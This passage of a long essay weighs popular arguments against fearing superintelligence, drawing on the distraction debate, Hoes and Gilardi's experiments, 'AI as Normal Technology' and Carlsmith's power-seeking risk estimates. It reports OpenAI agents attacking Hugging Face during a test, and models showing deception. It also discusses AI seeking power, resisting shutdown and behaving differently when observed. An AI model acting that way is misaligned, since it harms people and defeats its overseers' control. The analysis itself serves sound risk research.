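A present harm counts against the fear of superintelligence only if learning about it makes the future harm less likely. That could happen if, for example, a scandal over parole software led to strict laws that also kept later systems safe. But Acemoglu did not argue that. Without such a link, the present harm either is irrelevant to the danger from superintelligence or makes that danger a little more credible, because it shows that people deploy AI carelessly.

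Alexander's summary is somewhat unfair, however. The passages he quotes include a reason for not worrying, which is that almost all progress had been on narrow tasks and that AI did nothing close to true reasoning. With that premise, the op-ed is an argument that superintelligence is far off, followed by advice about priorities. This form of argument is respectable, but its conclusion depends on the premise, which was much easier to defend in 2021 than it is now.

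Alexander also questioned how much harm AI was doing at the time. Acemoglu devoted most of the op-ed to jobs, and cited a paper of his own as evidence that companies adopting AI hire fewer people. The paper found this for individual workplaces, but found no discernible effect on employment or wages across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI*, published the same year, Acemoglu (2021) wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the costs he described were imminent or substantial. He thought it useful to understand them anyway, before they became hard or impossible to reverse, which is much the same reason that people who study superintelligence give for starting early.

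Alexander agreed that one of the op-ed's examples, China's use of AI in the surveillance of Uyghurs, was real and extremely bad. He added that electricity also helps to power this surveillance, and that any general-purpose technology makes wrongdoing more efficient. He argued that superintelligence is different because it would be a new kind of actor, whose ethics people only partly control.

His readers disputed the climate analogy, and he answered several of them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*. Eugene Norman objected that climate change now and climate change in 2100 are the same process at different stages, whereas narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. Another reader, Souf, thought it was sleight of hand to describe all AI progress as movement along a line that ends in human-level AI, especially since Alexander himself called superintelligence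 something new.

Alexander replied that the path from current AI to superintelligence was fairly direct. A formula that scores prisoners for parole will never become superintelligent, but a program that learns might. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, then chess, then the Japanese game shogi, and he expected later programs to learn a wider and wider range of skills. He conceded that they might get stuck, perhaps because human motivation and attention depend on structures that AI lacks.

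Norman and Souf identified a real difference between climate and AI, but that difference doesn't justify the inference Alexander criticized. If present and future AI have little to do with each other, a biased parole formula gives no information about superintelligence and can't be a reason to stop worrying about it.

### Limited attention

A more careful version of the distraction argument leaves open whether superintelligence would be dangerous. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that recent advances may have made it more likely that a future system will wipe out humanity, but holds that other risks from AI are as important and much more urgent. It argues that a "rogue human" with AI could probably do anything a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Oxford professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) likewise want people to focus on today's problems,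 which experts have warned about for years.

This version of the claim depends on attention being scarce, which it often is. A parliamentary committee has limited time, and an official who spends the afternoon on a report about superintelligence can't spend it on one about housing algorithms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the scarcity a "false appearance", arguing that building safe machines would help with many other problems too. That may be true of some research, but the committee's time would still be limited.

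The total amount of attention can grow, though. Suppose society devotes an amount B of money and effort to the harms of AI, all of it to present ones. Talk of superintelligence then multiplies the total by g but takes a share s for itself. Present harms now get (1 − s)gB, which is more than before only if

g > 1 / (1 − s)

If a fifth of the total goes to superintelligence, the total has to grow by more than a quarter for work on present harms to gain. If half goes to superintelligence, the total has to more than double. The dispute about distraction is largely about how much the total grows and what share of it goes to superintelligence.

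Testing the claim also requires a comparison with what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Suppose a group that fights biased software raised $10 million last year and $12 million this year. If it would have raised $15 million without that talk, the talk cost it $3 million even though its income grew. Nobody can observe what the group would have raised, so the argument is hard to prove or refute.

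### Four alleged effects

Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' remarks into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment in AI;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while calling for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders focus their legislative proposals on AI that may exist in future.
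2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

Taken literally, the first premise requires all four effects, but any one of them might be enough to distract people, so it is fairer to consider them separately. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They are not entirely neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter that Gebru and her co-authors criticised.

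**Hype and investment.** Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of superintelligence caused this. Their simpler explanation is that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment could also pay for work on present problems.

Bender still thinks fear helps sell AI. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (May 2026) quotes her view, from a BBC article, that the companies' warnings belong to a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power" and draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which supported some of those warnings. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI then paused training and cancelled a release. But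 a company can be honest about a danger and still prefer to talk about that rather than its contractors' wages.

Executives are prominent in the debate. Many signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, as did academics, politicians and others. Swoboda and colleagues think executives owe their influence to money and existing power, as executives in the tobacco and energy industries did. But those industries usually played down the risks of their products.

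That comparison helps the critics a little, because industries rarely advertise their own dangers, and people will ask why this one does. Schneier on Security (2023) describes a technology elite with enormous power to shape the conversation, some of whom focus on the most extreme risks. Bender and Hanna complain that the AI executives who met President Biden in the summer of 2023 made only "toothless" voluntary commitments, which hinted at theoretical apocalyptic threats instead of real ones. But a risk of extinction seems a strange reason to let companies regulate themselves. If legislators believe in the risk, it gives them a much better reason to pass binding rules.

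Swoboda and colleagues found little sign that companies consistently steer discussion towards future risks. In February 2024, Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Google took the feature offline, and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. Later that year, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks.

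Neither example is strong evidence. Google was responding to a scandal, so it hadn't chosen the subject. The complaint against OpenAI was about what employees could tell regulators, and a company could restrict that while its chief executive talked about extinction in public. A better argument is that frightening people would be a risky way to avoid regulation, since frightened voters tend to ask for more of it.

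American evidence counts against the claim that fear of superintelligence distracts politicians from present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly on the grounds that smaller, specialised models could prove just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but there is no obvious sign that he did so because of fear of superintelligence. Politicians who want fewer rules for AI of any kind may be a greater threat to protections against present harms.

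Britain is a better example for the critics. The government's AI summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. But a House of Lords committee said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee thought a catastrophe less likely but did not rule it out.

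Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. They note that public interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had held steady or grown by 2023, and that organisations working on it were still receiving money. This evidence makes a collapse of attention very unlikely, but it can't rule out a smaller loss, for the same reason that the group's income couldn't in the earlier example.

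### A test with 10,800 people

The best direct test is a set of three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part more than once.

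The researchers assigned people to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

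If the distraction argument holds for public opinion, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about immediate harms. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed average ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
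| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| The same | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects existed, 69 tests at that threshold would produce three or four significant results on average, so Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards.

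The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. In the first study they also raised concern about immediate harms, the opposite of what the critics would expect. The only result that supports the critics came from the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the p-value was adjusted.

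The third study did not repeat that result. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely, at least among Americans. But the second study also included Britons, and it asked each person to rate one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the third asked everyone to rate all of them. Hoes and Gilardi describe the results on immediate harms as mixed and say they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fairer summary than the flat denial in their title.

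In the third study, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

These experiments measured opinions, while many critics are worried about institutions. People using a rating scale can report more worry about everything at once, but a legislature has to choose which bill to debate first and a foundation which grants to make. A minister might also neglect biased software because of a meeting with executives, even if no voter's opinion had changed. The participants read all five of their headlines in one sitting, but in a newspaper a story about doomsday may replace one about wrongful arrests. Hoes and Gilardi cite research that links alarmist coverage of AI with existential themes, so this kind of displacement is possible, though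 their experiments didn't test it. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to distract it from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such talk has not produced sustained public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find little in the story that relates to their own lives. Messages about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised more concern. If this is right, the distraction argument would be wrong about the public, and campaigners who want governments to control superintelligence might do better to talk about present harms.

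### Working on both, and where they conflict

Price thinks limited resources are a reason to study present and future risks together, because separate groups would duplicate work. He cites Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. If a law gave inspectors access to parole software, for instance, those inspectors could later examine more dangerous systems. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also reject the choice between the two concerns and argue that they share root causes. A company rushing to beat its rivals, for example, may release a biased hiring program one year and an uncontrollable system another year.

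Some research helps address both present harms and the risks of superintelligence. Alexander's example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. It could show how a program decides who gets parole, and might later show whether a far more capable system is hiding its real goals. The July attack on Hugging Face was both a present harm to a company and an early case of AI agents acting outside human control. Anyone who accepts the idea of accumulative risk has a further reason to work on present harms.

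One of Alexander's readers, Lizard Man, thought that fixing today's problems teaches people something about the long-term threat, but that the reverse may not be true. Alexander partly agreed, but didn't think people could put off work on the long-term threat entirely. He compared the situation to the Y2K bug. Programmers in 1970 couldn't have foreseen the computers of 2000, but they could have seen that storing only two digits of the year would cause trouble. A small change then would have saved an enormous amount of work in 1999.

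The two concerns do sometimes conflict. Swoboda and colleagues give training data as an example. Removing biased and abusive material may make a chatbot fairer, but under some models of existential risk it would do little to stop a superintelligence from pursuing the wrong goals. A laboratory with only one team to spare would have to choose which concern to address.

A law's scope raises a similar problem. If it covers only the largest models, it will miss a small program that wrongly cuts off someone's benefits, but if it covers every program that makes decisions about people, inspectors may have little time left for the largest models.

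Gebru and her co-authors also object to phrases such as "powerful digital minds" because these suggest that a machine is responsible for what it does. They insist that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". But someone who studies loss of control has to describe what a system might do against its builders' wishes, which is hard to do without talking about the system's goals. A court could still hold the builders liable whether or not the system is described as having goals.

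The conflict over power may be the hardest to settle. If governments allowed only a few licensed companies to build the most capable systems, inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but those companies would gain more of the concentrated power that Gebru and her co-authors want to reduce. If anyone could build and share such systems, power might be less concentrated, but nobody could recall a dangerous model once thousands of people had copied it.

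## The view that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, combines the two popular replies to fear of superintelligence. It argues that AI is already here as an ordinary tool and that no sudden leap to superintelligence is coming.

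"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mean that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this takes neither a technical breakthrough nor drastic laws. The essay describes what they consider the median outcome and leaves out military AI. It goes further than most newspaper columns on the subject by explaining what would slow AI down and making testable predictions.

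### From invention to diffusion

A new AI method affects the economy only after researchers invent it, companies build products with it, and people and firms begin to use those products. Diffusion through the whole economy usually takes longest, because organisations, habits and sometimes laws also have to change. Very fast progress in AI research therefore does not necessarily lead to fast economic change.

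Factory owners gained little when they first replaced their steam engines with electric power. The large gains came only after they realised that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, and rearranged their factories around the production line. They also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station opened, electricity hardly showed up in the productivity statistics.

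Building products can be slow too. DeepMind's AlphaZero could learn chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced data for improving the software further. The process took over two decades because companies couldn't test the cars freely where a mistake might kill somebody.

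Some mistakes appear only when people use the product. The company Epic built a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in testing, but it relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulations meant to prevent them, to keep diffusion slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm.

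*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) also warns against confusing access with use. It notes that OpenAI can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people at once, yet almost a year after the company released "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found a similar gap among 1,260 social scientists. About 81% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run analysis code by themselves. It is debatable whether this adoption is slow, since such agents had been widely available for only about a year.

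### Power and intelligence

Like Kelly, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can rank minds on a single scale. They also argue for measuring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, instead of intelligence. People have gained most of their power from knowledge and tools. A modern engineer has much the same brain as a prehistoric hunter but would seem superintelligent to him. If AI is another such tool, better AI also makes the people who use it more capable. The comparison should therefore be between AI working alone and people working with AI.

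On this view, people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would become more capable, and their capabilities would then bring them power that people couldn't take back. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that very capable systems will get power, so they concentrate on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from getting that much power.

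Chess is an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because people with AI have no advantage there over AI alone. A grandmaster with the best chess program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like this. Chess rewards very fast calculation, but an election may be decided by a scandal that nobody could have foreseen, and more calculation doesn't help with that. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple tools at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

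Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think we are near the limit of how well anything can forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their guide that he had missed the point, because they attribute human ability to training and tools, not biology. Their reply answers the remark about evolution but leaves a practical problem. If a bank finds that its forecasts are just as good without the human team, it has little reason to keep paying the team, however much AI has improved the team's work.

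### Control by ordinary means

Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes, trusting the AI to make safe decisions and having a person approve each one. Engineers have many methods between these extremes. A hospital that let an AI agent order supplies could cap each order at $500 and prevent the agent from changing that limit. It could make every order reversible for a day and halt all orders automatically if the total tripled. These measures would limit the damage from many kinds of mistake even if nobody knew whether the agent's goals were right.

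They expect companies to adopt such controls mainly because carelessness is bad for business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the industry, while Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety, had to sell it. They admit that social media turned out differently. People can usually tell when a car has caused an injury, but it is much harder to prove that a recommendation algorithm has harmed someone. Social media companies therefore had less reason to be careful, and regulators were slow to act.

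They doubt the story of the paperclip maximizer for the same reason. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it. An AI system that took orders so literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

This argument is convincing for clumsy systems, but less so for a system that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early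 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further observations settled the question. But an AI system, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when it is being observed.

Critics have focused on this part of the essay. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of its claims, including that control is enough without alignment and that societies can give speculative risks a low priority. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and the critic admits to wanting this too.

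### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to aim for resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm from AI and recover from it, whatever its source. The alternative is nonproliferation, in which governments try to restrict the most capable AI to a few organisations, for example by requiring licences or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

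The May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that nonproliferation worked moderately well for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI depends on no comparably scarce material. The main techniques are widely known and, according to the paper, open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to delay the spread of dangerous abilities for longer would have to control more and more of what companies and researchers may publish.

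Proponents of this view point out that the American government once tried to restrict encryption software because it might help criminals. It imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Officials and courts later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. When computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, people responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws, without restricting access to computers.

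For biological weapons, resilience would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against terrorists whether or not they use AI. Such measures need action from many agencies, companies and local bodies, so they are much harder to order than a ban on one company's model. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the federal government isn't known for being good at this kind of coordination, and that its record on resilience has been poor so far.

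### Effects on output in 2026

If AI is a normal technology, it should speed up individual tasks well before it speeds up whole industries. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern in software, where AI tools have spread unusually fast. The study covered more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers who hadn't. Tools that complete a programmer's half-written code raised coding activity by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

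According to MIT Sloan, the extra coding led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They explain the gap by human bottlenecks, since people still have to do much of the work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard formula in economics shows how much this matters:

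output = [0.57 C^(−3) + 0.43 H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

C is the amount of coding, H is the human work around it, and both start at 1. The exponent −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. The weights are illustrative, but they fit the result for releases, because raising C by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 30%. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only about 32% in this example. But if C were 2.8 and AI also doubled the rate of the surrounding work, raising H to 2, output would reach 2.3 times its original level. AI's effects may therefore have been slow so far because it is weak at the rest of the job, and they could speed up fairly quickly if that changed.

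Narayanan doubts that it will change soon. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, he estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. Engineers also have to find out what customers need and understand a program well enough to take responsibility for it. He compared the engineers of the future to crane operators, who control the machine while it does the lifting.

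Narayanan also presented measurements of reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so a company can use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at every task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Most tests don't distinguish between these two cases. When his team measured consistency and related qualities in models released over about 24 months, they found that accuracy had risen a lot but reliability had risen by only five to ten percentage points.

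People's impressions of how much AI helps them are a poor guide. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* describes METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI but thought it had made them 20% faster. The AI tools they used are now out of date, and METR's later estimates aren't reliable enough to show how much current tools help. The trial is still a reason to be careful with self-reported gains, such as the twelvefold gains that Anthropic's staff claimed.

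Other evidence points to faster effects. In Demirer's study, coding gains from the latest type of tool were more than four times those from the earliest, and METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. AI companies' revenue has also grown very quickly. By late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $27 billion a quarter, and customers are unlikely to pay that much for something they barely use.

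Revenue doesn't measure how much customers gain from their spending, though. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed earlier in the year had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms. Factory owners likewise bought electrical equipment long before they learned to profit from it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect rapid sales and slow results in the early years, but a much faster transformation could begin the same way.

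### Harm that doesn't wait for diffusion

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their account of jobs but not of safety. His May 2026 column, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, prompted their essay on government intervention. According to that essay, he argued that AI is unlike earlier technologies because it can develop dangerous abilities that its makers didn't expect.

In reply, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise anything. A criminal gang can start using an AI system that finds software flaws the evening it gets it. The hospital it attacks may have to find the money, hire a contractor and go a weekend without patients' records before it can install the fix.

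Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. They note that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than any person could, and that anyone could download them. Defenders benefited more, partly because they had fuller access to the systems they were protecting. In the early years, however, teenagers knocked major shopping sites and search engines offline. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the next transition to be smooth by default either, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

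Another objection is that AI can be dangerous before it has any customers. The guide says that benefits and risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in one of OpenAI's own tests. Counting an internal test as deployment would save the claim, but it would also mean that AI can do harm before it has passed through any of the slow stages that were supposed to give people time to respond.

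Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that well-defended systems are harder to attack, wherever the attack comes from. This is true and supports their emphasis on resilience. Outsiders also need to know when an incident has happened. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that similar incidents could go unreported in Europe unless regulators read the law with its purpose in mind.

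### Common ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out within two weeks of each other, and readers soon treated them as opposites. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others.

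The statement's central concept is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over one task, people will move to another, and whatever AI still can't do will limit the pace of change. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal, because it would learn the new tasks at least as well as people did. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

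They don't expect this to happen. They believe no company can build strong AGI in a laboratory, because the system would have to learn from long experience in the real world. They also think people will do many jobs better than AI for at least the next 50 years. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, and Lifland's was 2035.

The agreement extends to policy. Both sides say that alignment is unsolved, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that present AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. But *AI 2027* expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more and more superhuman, so it considers alignment essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor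 rely more on those other controls.

Parts of the statement quickly became outdated. Both sides thought most existing tests would soon be too easy for AI, so its high scores in 2026 don't favour either side. But they also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By Todd's count, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026, though people may have helped with some. A month later, the AI Futures Project's members all thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027. They don't equate this with strong AGI, but would expect it to lead to strong AGI fairly soon. The two sides now probably agree less about the next few years than they did.

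### What would count against the view

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their guide that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, and that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities rise quickly. That is consistent, but it makes their view hard to refute, because the results AI companies announce most often have little bearing on whether it is right.

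"AI as Normal Technology" makes a forecast about persuasion that is testable in principle but hard to test in practice. The forecast covers only persuasion that leads people to act against their own interests. The paper discounts an experiment in which an AI system persuaded people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, since people often give to charity anyway. In a convincing test, participants would have to lose something that mattered to them, and a responsible researcher wouldn't run it.

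The claim about slow diffusion is easier to check. If hospitals, courts and banks handed important decisions to AI within a few years, without the long period of trial and reorganisation that electricity needed, the essay would be wrong about its main mechanism. Narayanan and Kapoor call the speed of adoption a key measure to watch.

Their position on recursive self-improvement has become a little more cautious. In 2025 they said their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, though they admitted in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In July 2026 Narayanan said it holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as his example. He still isn't very worried, because he sees a long way to go before AI could replace the creativity of the world's AI researchers. He does think a company could soon make its models much faster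 and more efficient by letting AI try thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that work. In August, he and Kapoor published an essay with early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research (listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*).

He also argues, much as Kelly did, that self-improvement wouldn't automatically lead to superintelligence, because real-world experiments such as clinical trials would still take years. This argument is less reassuring about sabotage or theft, which don't require such trials.

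Narayanan and Kapoor say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale rather than slightly. Most of the policies they recommend would still be useful even in that case, including audits, early warning systems and better protection for hospitals and power grids. The exception is the wide release of open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to pursue such releases cautiously and be ready to change course, though a change of course would come too late for models already released.

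## How existential risk analysis differs from the popular arguments

Analysts of existential risk usually divide the danger into steps and estimate how likely each one is. Anyone who disagrees can then point to the step they reject. In popular arguments against the fear of superintelligence, critics seldom say which step they reject, and some of the arguments don't contradict any step.

The best-known analysis of this kind is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. He estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He chose that year because he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to find out whether he was right.

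### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. They also understand fairly accurately what power over people would let them do. A system could have all three properties and still be bad at many other things, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

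Carlsmith thinks such systems would have a reason to seek power because power helps with almost any objective, as does staying switched on. For example, an AI system told to maximise a shipping company's profits could do this better with more money and computers. Carlsmith contrasts this danger with a nuclear accident, in which contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to outwit the people cleaning it.

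The table gives his premises in plain words. Each estimate assumes that all the premises above it are true, so the last column is a running product.

| Premise (by 2070) | Estimate | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility: people can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Difficulty: systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
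| 4. Damage: some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

He doubts the incentives mainly because collections of specialised programs might be able to do the work without planning anything. As he uses the word, people can have an incentive to build a dangerous machine even if nobody wants it to be dangerous. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, they have an incentive to make flammable tables.

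He gave the difficulty premise only 40% because a system needs to be safe only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every imaginable one. Its makers can limit its abilities and monitor what it does, and he expected ordinary tests to reveal many problems early. He also expected plenty of warnings before any trillion-dollar disaster. He put the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so the damage in premise 4 equals roughly six Katrinas. That is still very far from the end of human control, but he thought a world that had let things go so wrong might not recover.

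### How one premise changes the total

Because the estimates multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the total. Someone who thinks it is twice as likely that safe systems are harder to build than unsafe ones would put premise 3 at 80% and get about 10%. Someone who thinks people would almost always regain control might put premise 5 at 4% and get 0.5%. Being certain that the systems are feasible would raise the total only to 7.9%. Rapid progress in AI therefore can't raise Carlsmith's total much unless it also changes the later estimates.

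His estimates weren't stable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

Other people's estimates differed even more from Carlsmith's. Among researchers who reviewed the report for Open Philanthropy, overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from Thorstad, who gave the difficulty premise 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. In 2023 a group of superforecasters estimated the same six premises. Their estimates were higher than Carlsmith's for the first three (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower for the last three (25%, 5% and 40%), and they put the overall risk at 1%.

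The superforecasters were less worried than Carlsmith because they expected people to contain the damage, even though they thought powerful AI was more likely to arrive and more likely to be hard to make safe than he did. A columnist who tells readers to relax because superintelligence is far off is giving a different reason, which these forecasters mostly didn't share.

### Objections to multiplying the estimates

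Carlsmith warned about three problems with his method. One is that people find it hard to assume the earlier premises are true when they estimate the probability of a later one. Someone asked about disempowerment may picture today's world, with its working courts and power stations, instead of one where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. This mistake would make the overall probability estimate too low.

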